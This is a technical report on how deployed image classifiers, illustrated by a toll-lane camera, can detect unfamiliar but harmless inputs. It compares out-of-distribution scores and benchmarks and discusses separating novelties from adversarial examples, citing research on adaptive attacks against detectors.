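# How a deployed vision system should respond to unfamiliar inputs that are not attacks

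## What novelty detection means and what has to be decided

For a deployed vision system, novelty detection means detecting that an image is unlike the training data and determining that it was not meant as an attack. For example, the software behind a toll-lane camera might sort vehicles into five classes: motorcycle, car, van, bus and heavy truck. A car model released the week before then drives through. The training data contains no pictures of this model, but the vehicle is plainly a car and the driver isn't trying to cheat. Someone has to decide in advance what the system does with such an image.

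The most direct guidance comes from the OWASP AI Exchange, an open-source publication on the security of AI systems. It has more than 170 authors, according to its *AI Security Overview*, and its text changes continually. Its chapter on attacks against deployed models, *Input threats*, uses the newly released car as an example and lists three responses. The system may trigger another use case, which at the toll lane could mean sending the picture to a clerk. It may log the input specifically, so that engineers can find it later. Or it may let the model process the input, if the operator expects the model to generalise, that is, to give correct answers on inputs unlike its training data. An operator can combine these responses, such as by charging the car toll and keeping the picture.

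The short passage sets two conditions, that an unfamiliar input is not malicious and that the model will generalise to it, but it includes no test for either. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding whether these conditions hold.

### Why the camera always has an answer

The software in the camera is a classifier, a program that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list. A neural network of this kind computes one score per class and returns the class with the highest score, as Lust and Condurache (2020), in *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks*, set out:

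y = argmaxᵢ F(x)ᵢ

Here x is the image, F(x)ᵢ is the score for class i, and y is the answer. The last step before this choice is usually the softmax function, which turns the network's raw scores z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

This procedure cannot output "none of these". It still produces five numbers that add up to 1 for a horse, a blank frame or a snow-covered lens, and the toll system sends a bill based on the largest.

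The largest output is a misleading measure of the model's confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explained in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that the exponential function grows fast, so a modest change in a raw score can change the output a lot. For example, if the five raw scores are 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the top class gets 56 percent. If the 2 is raised to a 5, it gets 96 percent. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, the largest output averaged 91 percent.

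*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic failure that doesn't involve noise. A network trained only to separate trucks from cars may confidently label a dog as a truck if the features that separate the two vehicles happen to match some of the dog's features. The network had no reason to learn the difference between dogs and vehicles because that was never part of its training task.

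### Two ways for an image to be unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, or unfamiliar input, differs markedly from the data the model learned from. The "distribution" is the pattern of images and labels that produced the training data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) write it as P(X, Y) in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, where X is the image and Y is its class. An image can depart from that pattern in two ways, with very different consequences for the toll.

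In an appearance shift, the image shows a known class under new conditions or in a new variety. Examples include the new car model, the first snow of the winter, and a replacement camera that renders colours differently. One of the system's existing labels is still correct, because a car under snow is still a car. Researchers call this covariate shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the usual definition, in which the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the distribution of labels for a given input, P(Y | X), stays the same.

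A new-class shift, which researchers call semantic shift, occurs when an image shows something that belongs to none of the model's classes. For example, if a farm tractor enters a toll lane and the tariff has no class for tractors, any class the network assigns will be wrong.

Which shift has occurred depends on the program's list of classes as well as the picture. A second program on the same camera might name each car's make and model to help police find stolen vehicles. The newly released car would be a new-class shift for that program, because its name is not on the list, but it is an appearance shift for the toll program. This dependence on the list has become more obvious with vision-language models, which match images to written descriptions and have learned from enormous collections of data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai,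 Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers working with such models now define an OOD image as one that belongs to none of the classes the user has named, rather than by its distance from the training data.

Yang and colleagues expect an ordinary image classifier to cope with appearance shift and to decline to answer under new-class shift. They allow exceptions in high-risk work such as medical image classification, where an operator may want the model to reject anything that departs from its training data, even if a right answer exists. However, experiments in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) showed that leading detectors relied heavily on changes in appearance, and so could easily flag known classes as OOD. A toll camera with such a detector might flag every car when it first snows.

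### Two meanings of "novelty"

OWASP and much of the research literature use "novelty detection" for different things. OWASP uses it for OOD input "that is recognized as not malicious", and its example is a new kind of car, which is a new variety of a known class. Yang and colleagues define it as finding test samples that fall into no training category, and note that some researchers call it "novel class detection". By their definition the new car is not a novelty, because it falls into the category "car". The OWASP page nonetheless refers readers to their survey for details.

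Later work mostly follows the survey. Miyai and colleagues keep novelty detection under semantic shift, and *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) also pairs "novel input detection" with semantic shift. Lust and Condurache, however, use the term for known classes in a different representation, such as photographs of house numbers shown to a network that learned handwritten digits. The digits are the same but look different, which is similar to OWASP's new car example.

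OWASP does share an attitude with Yang and colleagues. In their account, anomaly detection treats an odd sample as erroneous, fraudulent or malicious, while novelty detection treats it as useful material for later learning.

OWASP's option of letting the model process the input is sensible when the input is a new variety of a known class, but it is always a mistake when the input belongs to an unknown class, because the model has no correct label to assign. An engineer who connects a detector from the research on novel classes to that option would have the model classify inputs it cannot classify correctly.

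From here on, this report uses "novelty detection" in OWASP's sense. A "harmless novelty" is any OOD input that nobody made or placed to mislead the system, which includes both the new car and the farm tractor. Where the difference between them matters, the report names the type of shift. Most of the relevant evidence, though, is labeled OOD detection, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats as the umbrella term. Among papers that used vision-language models and appeared at leading venues by June 2024, Miyai and colleagues counted thirteen on OOD detection and two on novelty detection or the nearly identical task of semantic anomaly detection.

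### Familiar or unfamiliar, harmless or malicious

A malicious input is one that somebody made, altered or placed to make the system err. An adversarial example is a malicious input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misreads it. An input at the toll lane can be malicious, unfamiliar, both or neither.

| | Harmless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | A common hatchback passes in daylight. | Someone with access to the camera's data link changes a truck's picture imperceptibly, and the network reads a car. |
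| **Unfamiliar** | A newly released car model passes. | A haulier fixes a large printed pattern to the front of a truck so that the network reads a car. |

In its list of limitations, OWASP acknowledges every combination in the table, noting that anomalous input is not always malicious and that malicious input can look normal. It adds that detecting anomalous input is often ineffective against adversarial examples, because attackers design these images to resemble normal ones. Visible patches, such as the haulier's printed pattern, may still produce a detectable anomaly. A system that examines only unfamiliar images will therefore let the altered truck picture through, so the operator needs separate defences against it.

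The type of shift also doesn't show whether anyone intended to fool the system. Yang and colleagues count adversarial examples as covariate shift, alongside innocent changes of style. The truck with the printed pattern and the car under snow both still have a correct label, but only the truck's driver is trying to keep the system from assigning it.

An input is called "harmless" because of what people intended, but it can still have harmful consequences. An older version of the OWASP AI Exchange's *Threats through use* rightly warned that a model can produce false results "whether the input is malicious or not", though it went too far in calling such results likely on odd input as a general rule. Li and colleagues point out that engineers design networks and prepare training data so that answers survive mild changes of appearance, and the current OWASP text allows for a model that generalises.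 Still, if the network takes a new delivery van for a heavy truck, it will probably do so every time a van of that model passes, and the owners will pay the wrong toll even though nobody attacked the system.

A familiar input does not guarantee a correct output either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes gaps inside the familiar region, such as a particular traffic sign that a model failed to learn although its overall training score was the best available. The inputs on which a model is correct, called its model scope, therefore overlap with the familiar inputs but do not match them exactly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) makes the same distinction by examining the features inside the network.

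### A day's traffic

In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, the toll camera takes 100,000 pictures a day. Of these, 99,495 are ordinary, 500 are harmless novelties and 5 are attacks. The operator does not know how many of the 5 attacks look unfamiliar.

Even these few figures are a reason not to treat every unfamiliar picture as an attack. OWASP's reason for handling anomalous input is that unusual input is indicative of malicious activity. But if a perfect detector flagged all 500 novelties, all 5 attacks and nothing else, 99 percent of its alarms would still concern innocent drivers. Innocent novelties may also cause more damage than attacks. If the model misread one novelty in five, again a purely illustrative figure, it would produce 100 wrong bills a day, compared with at most 5 from attacks.

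A detector gives each image an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which measures how unfamiliar the image looks, and the system flags the image when the score passes a threshold. Because detectors are imperfect, a strict threshold flags many ordinary cars and a lax one misses unfamiliar ones. OWASP advises operators to run the detector on inputs from normal use and set the threshold to keep the false alarm rate acceptable.

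Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not require choosing a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe it as the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If unfamiliar images are the positives, a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random ordinary one nine times in ten. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

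A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Hendrycks and Gimpel, like Lust and Condurache, caution against relying on AUROC when one group is much larger than the other, as is the case with the toll camera. If a detector's threshold catches all 500 novelties and wrongly flags 5 percent of the ordinary pictures, its AUROC is at least 0.95. But that 5 percent amounts to about 4,975 pictures a day, so roughly ten of every eleven flagged pictures show nothing new.

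### The order of the decisions

The system first has to notice that a picture is unfamiliar. Otherwise it processes the new car like any other, and nobody decides how to handle it. The next step is to judge whether the picture is an attack. This should come before any judgement of accuracy, because an attacker chooses the input to make the model wrong and may well make it confidently wrong, in which case the model's confidence is not reliable evidence of its accuracy.

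If the picture doesn't seem to be an attack, the operator needs to know whether the model will still be right. The model will be wrong about the farm tractor, however good it is. Whether it is right about the new car depends on the model, and can't be determined from the picture's novelty or the driver's lack of bad intent. The system can choose a response only after this question is answered. It can charge the toll that the model proposes, or make a handover, which means passing the picture to another model, a person or a safe mode instead of acting on the model's answer. In either case it can also log the picture.

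## Detecting that an image is unfamiliar

To classify an image, the toll camera's network computes a long list of numbers that describe it, called features, and then computes the raw scores from those features. Most detectors turn the features, the raw scores or both into an OOD score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) separates methods that change how engineers train the network from methods that work on an already trained one. An operator who bought the classifier from a supplier will usually want the second kind, because those methods need no retraining and leave the classifier's answers unchanged.

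### Four OOD scores

Maximum softmax probability is the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. It treats an image as unfamiliar when the largest softmax output is low. Written so that a higher number means a stranger image, the score is:

1 − maxᵢ F(x)ᵢ

The softmax function discards some information. If every raw score rises by 3, the outputs stay exactly the same. The energy score keeps the overall level of the raw scores z, which tends to be higher for images of known classes:

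−log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The other two scores use the features, written h. For the Mahalanobis distance, an engineer computes the average features μ_c of each class c in the training data, and a covariance matrix V that records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, in units of that variation:

min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

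A small step in a direction in which cars hardly differ can therefore count for more than a large step in a direction in which they differ a lot. Nearest-neighbour distance needs no averages. The system stores the features of its training images and measures the plain distance from the new image to the k-th closest of them, h₍ₖ₎:

‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖

These scores can disagree about the same pictures. Suppose the network has only two features (a real one has hundreds or thousands) and the training data holds four cars, with features (3, 1), (5, 1), (4, 0.8) and (4, 1.2). Their average is (4, 1), and the variance is 0.5 in the first feature and 0.02 in the second. Picture A has features (6, 1) and raw scores 5, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Picture B has features (4, 2) and raw scores 2, −2, −3, −3 and −3.

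| OOD score | Picture A | Picture B | Stranger picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.04 | 0.04 | Tie |
| Energy | −5.04 | −2.04 | B |
| Mahalanobis distance (squared) | 8 | 50 | B |
| Nearest-neighbour distance (k = 1) | 1.0 | 0.8 | A |

The largest softmax output is 96 percent for both pictures, so the baseline cannot separate them. B has a high Mahalanobis distance because it differs from the cars in the feature that barely varies among them. A is farther than B from its closest stored car, so the nearest-neighbour score ranks A as more unfamiliar.

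Some detectors combine information from an image's features with the raw scores for each class. ViM (virtual-logit matching) measures how much of an image's features falls outside the main directions of variation in the training data, converts that amount into an extra raw score, and compares it with the scores of the real classes.

### Setting the threshold from familiar images

OWASP advises setting the threshold on inputs from normal use, which suits most operators because they rarely have a good sample of the unfamiliar images their system will encounter. For example, an engineer might compute the OOD scores of 20,000 ordinary toll pictures and set the threshold so that the 1,000 strangest reach or exceed it. The system will then flag about 5 percent of ordinary traffic. The pictures have to be ones that the network did not train on, because a network fits its training images closely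 and their scores tend to make them seem too familiar.

The resulting threshold can be low. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examines networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, a standard research collection. For two of these networks, accepting 95 percent of familiar images meant accepting every image whose largest softmax output was at least 38 percent.

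Researchers need unfamiliar test images to measure the detection rate, because familiar images can only be used to measure the rate of false alarms. They set the threshold so that 95 percent of familiar images pass, then count how many unfamiliar images also pass. Li and colleagues did this for 14 networks with the baseline, energy and two similar scores, and on average over 60 percent of the unfamiliar images passed.

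The method also has two practical limits. First, a threshold set to give a 5 percent false alarm rate on summer pictures keeps that rate only while incoming images look like summer pictures. Second, some detectors have settings, such as the k in nearest-neighbour distance, that engineers tune with examples of unfamiliar images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that several earlier papers tuned these settings on their test images, which makes results look better than they would be in service. Its benchmark uses separate images for tuning, from classes that do not appear in the test.

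### Detectors built on vision-language models

A vision-language model such as CLIP contains one network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called a vector, and another that does the same for text. Its developers trained the two together on images and their captions, so that the vectors for an image and a fitting description point in nearly the same direction. To build a toll classifier, an operator writes five descriptions, such as "a photo of a car" and "a photo of a bus", and the system picks the one whose vector is closest to the image's.

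The usual OOD score for such a system, maximum concept matching, carries the softmax baseline over to these similarities. If v is the image's list of numbers, tᵢ is that of description i, cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the scores differ, the score is:

1 − maxᵢ [exp(cos(v, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(v, tⱼ)/τ)]

A newly released car should match "a photo of a car" well, so this detector will tend to let it through, as the toll operator wants. The farm tractor is harder to flag because it may match "a photo of a heavy truck" much better than the other four descriptions, and the score depends only on how the five matches compare.

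The operator could add descriptions of things outside the tariff, such as "a photo of a tractor", but that only helps with things that somebody thought of. Li and colleagues found a similar limit when they gave an ordinary classifier an extra class for unfamiliar objects. They trained it to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then correctly handled bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

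CLIP's broad training has not guaranteed better detection. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that CLIP with written descriptions did well on simple artificial images but was not competitive with ordinary ImageNet classifiers on photographs of new classes. Networks that started from CLIP and then trained further on ImageNet were among the most accurate classifiers in the study, but they detected new classes surprisingly poorly. Networks first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with many more labelled classes, generally did better. These 2023 results concern particular models, so an operator should test a newer model rather than assume that it shares the weakness.

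### How much the kind of shift matters

At the NeurIPS 2024 conference, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, in *Expecting The Unexpected*, presented BROAD, a benchmark that covers five kinds of shift. The familiar images come from ImageNet-1K. The unfamiliar ones are photographs of new classes, adversarial examples, synthetic images from two image generators, photographs with one of four corruptions at full strength, and photographs that show at least two known classes at once. A truck loaded with cars would be an example of the last kind at the toll lane. The researchers ran existing detectors on two networks, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and avoided training or tuning the detectors on unfamiliar images. These are some of the AUROCs for the vision transformer:

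| Detector | New classes | Adversarial | Synthetic | Corrupted | Several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.906 | 0.585 | 0.648 | 0.786 | 0.719 |
| Energy | 0.955 | 0.597 | 0.659 | 0.838 | 0.713 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.974 | 0.748 | 0.690 | 0.833 | 0.634 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.892 | 0.856 | 0.725 | 0.956 | 0.261 |
| ViM | 0.958 | 0.569 | 0.610 | 0.798 | 0.685 |
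| Combination of eight scores | 0.950 | 0.827 | 0.785 | 0.928 | 0.733 |

ViM detects new classes almost perfectly but performs close to chance on adversarial examples. The Mahalanobis distance over all layers is the best of these detectors on corrupted images, but it scores only 0.261 on pictures with several classes. That is far below chance (0.5), so it usually ranks such pictures as more familiar than ordinary ones. Attacks can have the same effect. On ResNet-50, the energy score reached only 0.185 on images that a standard attack had altered to fool that network, even though the attack did not target the detector. An attacker who knows the detector can target it too.

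Two of the corruptions matter directly to a toll operator. Heavy artificial snow cut the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 74 to 16 percent, and the energy score detected it well, with an AUROC of 0.943. Extreme brightness cut accuracy to 56 percent, but the energy score detected it less well, with an AUROC of only 0.758. A moderate change can therefore cause many errors and still be hard to detect.

Whether a detector should flag snow is debatable. BROAD rewards a detector that does. Zhang and colleagues, in the part of their benchmark that includes changed conditions, count a blurry photograph of a dog as familiar and penalise a detector that flags it. The same detector can therefore score high on one benchmark and low on the other, so an operator has to decide which behaviour they want before interpreting either score.

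The last row of the table is the researchers' own method. They computed eight scores for each of 45,000 familiar images, then fitted a statistical model to the combinations of scores from the images that the network had classified correctly. An image is suspicious if its combination is rare, even when each score looks normal by itself. Averaged over the five kinds of shift, the method's AUROC was 0.844, compared with 0.776 for the best single detector. The full version takes more than eleven times as long as running the vision transformer alone. A faster version with five scores averaged 0.827 and added 25 percent to the running time. The gains were smaller on ResNet-50, where the best combination averaged 0.739.

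### Where detectors stand

Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods and found that none was consistently best. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they reported separate results for "near" test sets, on which detection is hard, and "far" ones, on which it is easier. The softmax baseline scored 0.760 on near sets and 0.852 on far ones. Nearest-neighbour distance did worse on near sets (0.711) but better on far ones (0.902). The best method for already trained networks was ASH, which trims and rescales the features before computing the energy. It scored 0.782 on near sets and 0.957 on far ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, ASH scored well below the baseline, and nearest-neighbour distance did best on the near sets.

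A larger experiment, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, January 2026), suggests why rankings change so much. It tested 21 detectors on each of 56 versions of ResNet-50 that had been trained on the same photographs in different ways. Detection improved with classification accuracy only up to the standard version's level, about 76 percent, and then declined slightly, although many people had assumed that a more accurate classifier also makes a better detector. Some modern training techniques, such as blending pairs of images, compress the features, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

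The pairing of detector and training method explained 21 percent of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. Several of the top detectors performed at or near their best on the network with standard training, which researchers usually use to develop detectors. For networks with more elaborate training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend methods based on distances or feature statistics, including nearest-neighbour distance. Their main experiment covers a single network design, but a smaller check on vision transformers gave similar results. A toll operator whose supplier delivers a more accurate model should test the detector again, because it may work less well with the new model.

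### Familiar objects in the test sets

Some of the published AUROCs are too low because some test images labelled unfamiliar show an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets for ImageNet. They found known objects in 59.5 percent of the sample from a set of place images, where "hayfield" overlaps with the known class "hay". The share was 41.6 percent in SSB-hard, one of the two near sets of Zhang and colleagues, and 20.2 percent in ImageNet-O, which BROAD uses.

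Some benchmark images labelled unfamiliar also contain familiar objects, and these images penalise good networks in particular. If a photograph of a flying fox also shows oranges in the background, a strong network may recognise the oranges with confidence, and the benchmark counts this as a failure to detect that the image is unfamiliar. Removing such images cut the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar by more than half in some cases.

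The images in ImageNet-O were selected because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence. This probably explains much of why the baseline's AUROC on that set in BROAD was only 0.286, compared with 0.883 for the same network and score on photographs of plants.

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built a clean test set, NINCO, and checked each of its 5,879 images by hand. Their best detector, the Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer, still missed 98 percent of Galápagos fur seals, which the network mostly mistook for sea lions, and 84 percent of doughnuts, which it mistook for bagels. The toll camera has the same difficulty with a farm tractor that resembles a truck.

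Simple images also caused failures. On one modern network, both ViM and the Mahalanobis distance accepted every all-black, all-white and all-grey image as familiar, while the softmax baseline flagged them all as unfamiliar. A toll camera produces such frames when its sensor fails or something covers the lens. A separate check for blank images takes little compute and does not depend on the network.

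### Whether the scores measure the right thing

Li and colleagues argue that better scores and cleaner test sets will not solve the problem. An operator wants to know whether an image comes from a different source than the training data, but scores based on softmax outputs or logits measure how uncertain the network is about the label, and scores based on features measure how far the image lies from the training images. Either quantity can be low for an unfamiliar image and high for a familiar one.

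One experiment demonstrated the problem with using a network's features to detect unfamiliar images. A small network learned to separate aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95 percent accuracy. When it was then shown dogs, their features overlapped almost completely with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

To find out how well any feature-based detector could perform, researchers trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of images labeled as familiar or unfamiliar, then tested it on new images. No real detector has such labels, so they argue that no score built on the same features can remove the errors the oracle makes. The oracle made errors on the difficult test sets with all four networks in the main experiment. An error of over 5 percent remained even with the largest version of DINOv2, a model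 that Meta trained on a vast collection of images. Calling this error irreducible is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier can only separate the images with a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate more of them.

Real detectors did much worse than the oracle because only a few directions among the features distinguish a given kind of unfamiliar image, and the rest add noise. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by over 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required the unfamiliar images, and the directions that worked best for one test set made detection worse on others.

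For label uncertainty, they used ImageNet photographs that show several objects. These are familiar by definition, but networks are unsure about them because several labels fit. The AUROC for separating them from new classes was only around 0.6. They also found that networks were as confident about striped textures as about familiar images. The texture result is weaker than it looks, because Bitterwolf and colleagues noticed that the striped images often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class.

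Li and colleagues considered several remedies, including training the network to be uncertain about a collection of outside images. This helped with most new classes, but it cut accuracy by over 10 percent on known classes under changed conditions. For a toll camera, that would mean more wrong bills in bad weather.

Another approach is to model the familiar images directly and flag whatever is improbable. This can fail even when the model is accurate. Suppose each image is represented by one number, around 0 for familiar images and around 2 for unfamiliar ones, with the same spread. An accurate model of the familiar images assigns −2 and 2 the same low probability, although an image at −2 is almost certainly familiar. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, assigns lower probability to larger values throughout this range, so it detects the unfamiliar images better. The relevant quantity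 is the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x), and the familiar data supplies only the denominator.

The strongest evidence for the defence comes from a study by Krumpl and colleagues, although they did not write it as a reply. If detectors only measured label uncertainty, they should do worse at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones when the network misclassifies the familiar ones. The softmax baseline does do worse, with an AUROC of 0.907 when the network had classified the familiar images correctly and 0.677 when it had misclassified them. GRAM, which compares statistics of the features at many layers with those of the training images, scored 0.897 in both cases. It was also no better than chance at identifying the network's mistakes, so it does not measure label uncertainty.

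This answers only part of the criticism. GRAM still depends on features that the network learned for another purpose. It could miss the dogs for the same reason the Mahalanobis distance does, unless earlier layers preserve a difference that the last layer drops. Its average score also includes easy test images, such as handwritten digits. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, GRAM scored only 0.617 on the near sets for ImageNet.

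Li and colleagues are right that scores based on a classifier's by-products cannot guarantee detection of a new class, as the fur seal and doughnut examples show on clean data. The scores are still useful because they catch many images that differ strongly from the training data. Li and colleagues also accept that training on more classes generally helps. An operator can use a flag as a reason to look more closely, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence that an image is familiar. Whether the model's answer is likely to be right is a separate question, and label uncertainty may be a better guide to it.

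### When the system has to find the object first

The methods above are for systems that assign one label to each image. Many deployed systems instead use an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object it finds and assigns each box a class. A toll operator might use one where a single camera covers several lanes.

An unknown object can cause an object detector to fail in two ways. In training, the detector learns to treat everything outside the labelled boxes as background, so it may draw no box around a horse-drawn cart, and the system then records an empty lane. Or it may draw a box around the cart and confidently label it a van.

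An OOD score can help only with the mislabelled cart, because the system computes the score for each box. A missed object has no box and therefore no score, so changing the threshold won't recover it. Tests should count missed unknown objects separately from mislabelled ones. Otherwise, the OOD detector could appear to perform well simply because the hardest objects were never scored. At a toll lane, the operator can also compare the camera with another sensor. If a sensor in the road detects a vehicle and the camera system doesn't, the system should save the image.

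### What the flags contain at the toll camera

Suppose that on the toll camera's invented day of 100,000 pictures, the threshold flags 5 percent of the familiar images, 80 percent of the novelties and 60 percent of the attacks.

| | Pictures | Share flagged | Flags | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 99,495 | 5% | 4,975 | – |
| Harmless novelties | 500 | 80% | 400 | 100 |
| Attacks | 5 | 60% | 3 | 2 |
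| Total | 100,000 | | 5,378 | 102 |

About 7 percent of the flags are novelties, and roughly one in 1,800 is an attack. A clerk who spent ten seconds on each flagged picture would need about 15 hours to get through the day's flags.

The assumed 80 percent detection rate is also optimistic. In the tests by Li and colleagues, detectors using scores based on the network's outputs caught fewer than 40 percent of unfamiliar images at this false alarm rate. At 40 percent, the toll camera's detector would flag 200 unfamiliar images instead of 400, and they would make up about 4 percent of all flags.

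If a higher threshold flagged only 1 percent of familiar images, half of the novelties, and 2 attacks, the clerk would receive 1,247 images, and one in five would be a novelty. The system would miss the other 250 novelties.

These proportions hold only on a normal day. If the detector flagged 30 percent of ordinary traffic because of the first snow, it would produce about 30,000 flags by evening, nearly all of them for known vehicles under snow.

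## Telling a harmless novelty from an attack

A flag shows that a picture looks unfamiliar, but the picture alone is usually poor evidence of intent. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) arranges unfamiliar inputs by how far they depart from the training data. Adversarial examples lie closest, because they are ordinary images changed imperceptibly, and harmless changes of style or setting lie farther away. A detector that measures this distance will therefore tend to rank a snow-covered car as stranger than a truck picture that someone altered on the camera's data link.

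Visible attacks can be just as ambiguous. *Resilience and Security of Deep Neural Networks Against Intentional and Unintentional Perturbations* (Sayyed, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mentions attacks that imitate shadows, raindrops and laser beams. A dark stripe across a truck could be the shadow of a toll gantry or something the haulier painted on.

A serious error does not prove that there was an attack. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a trailer near Williston, Florida, and the driver died. According to Karunanayake and colleagues, the vision system mistook the trailer's white side for bright sky. They call the trailer a "natural adversarial example", although nobody put it there to deceive the car.

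### One score for novelties and attacks

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, NeurIPS 2018) proposed using a single score, based on the Mahalanobis distance, to detect both harmless novelties and attacks. The method measures the distance at several layers of the network and uses a small statistical model to weigh the layers. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.991 on photographs of house numbers and between 0.916 and 0.999 on images from four attack methods. With weights fitted using only the simplest attack, the AUROC on the other three still ranged from 0.781 to 0.989.

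Even with a perfect score of this kind, the toll operator would not know what to do, because the farm tractor and the altered truck picture would both exceed the threshold. Lee and colleagues compared each group with familiar images but did not compare the two groups with each other. They also used fixed attack methods that were not adapted to the detector.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first attacker didn't know that a detector existed, the second knew its type and training method, and the third also knew its exact parameters. Even against the first attacker, six of the ten detectors worked much less well than people had believed. Two detectors that caught about 98 percent of altered handwritten digits did badly on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, where catching 70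 percent of the attacks meant flagging 40 percent of ordinary images.

Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors they tested by assuming the attacker knew about the detector and searching for images that fooled both it and the classifier. Five of the detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial examples were not.

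### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that reliable detection would imply something researchers do not know how to achieve. The proof uses a distance d between images, such as the largest change in any pixel, and a limit ε on how far an attacker may alter an image.

A classifier is robust on an image at distance ε if it gives the correct class for every image within ε of it. A detector, in this proof, is a classifier that may also reject an image. The detector is robust at distance ε if it classifies the original image correctly and, for every altered image within ε, either names the correct class or rejects the image. Requiring the correct class for the original image rules out a detector that rejects everything.

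Tramèr shows that anyone who has a detector robust at ε can build a classifier robust at ε/2. Suppose that x is an unaltered picture of a truck, and that an attacker has changed it into x̂, which lies at most ε/2 away. The new classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector names a class, the classifier returns that class.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the class of that image. If there is none, it guesses.

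If the detector names a class for x̂, that class must be "truck", because x̂ lies within ε of x and the detector is robust there. If the detector rejects x̂, the search cannot fail, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other image x′ instead, but x′ cannot be far from the original:

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

Within that distance, the detector never accepts a misclassified image, so the classifier returns "truck" again. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

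Nobody could use this classifier at a toll lane, because searching all the images near x̂ is intractable for a neural network. But it uses the detector unchanged and needs no more training data. Tramèr cites evidence that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, so he sees little reason to expect a breakthrough from extra computation alone. A claim to detect attacks at ε therefore deserves as much scepticism as a claim to classify correctly at ε/2.

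Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known at the time. Lee and colleagues' results, for example, implied at least 81 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 10 of its 255 brightness steps, while the best known classifier reached 59 percent. Their measurements may well be accurate for the four attacks they tried, but it is implausible that the detector protects against every attack of that size. He attributes most of the inflated claims to a lack of tests with attackers who adapt to the detector.

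The theorem leaves open whether robust detection is possible. Tramèr notes that human vision suggests robust classification is possible, and that a detector might contain a real breakthrough. He also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields an equally slow detector robust at ε, so allowing a system to reject images can help it withstand alterations up to twice as large. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees closely match this. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier reached 39 percent accuracy against changes of 4 brightness steps, and a certified detector reached 37 percent against changes of 8.

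The theorem also does not cover several situations at the toll lane. It concerns an attacker who finds the worst alteration within a given distance, so a detector may still catch someone who downloads a standard attack and knows nothing about the defence. Printed patterns are excluded because a patch is usually measured by the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, and that measure does not obey the inequality that the proof requires. The detector in the proof receives only the image, so the theorem also excludes a system that gets an axle count from a sensor in the road.

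### Tests of OOD detectors under attack

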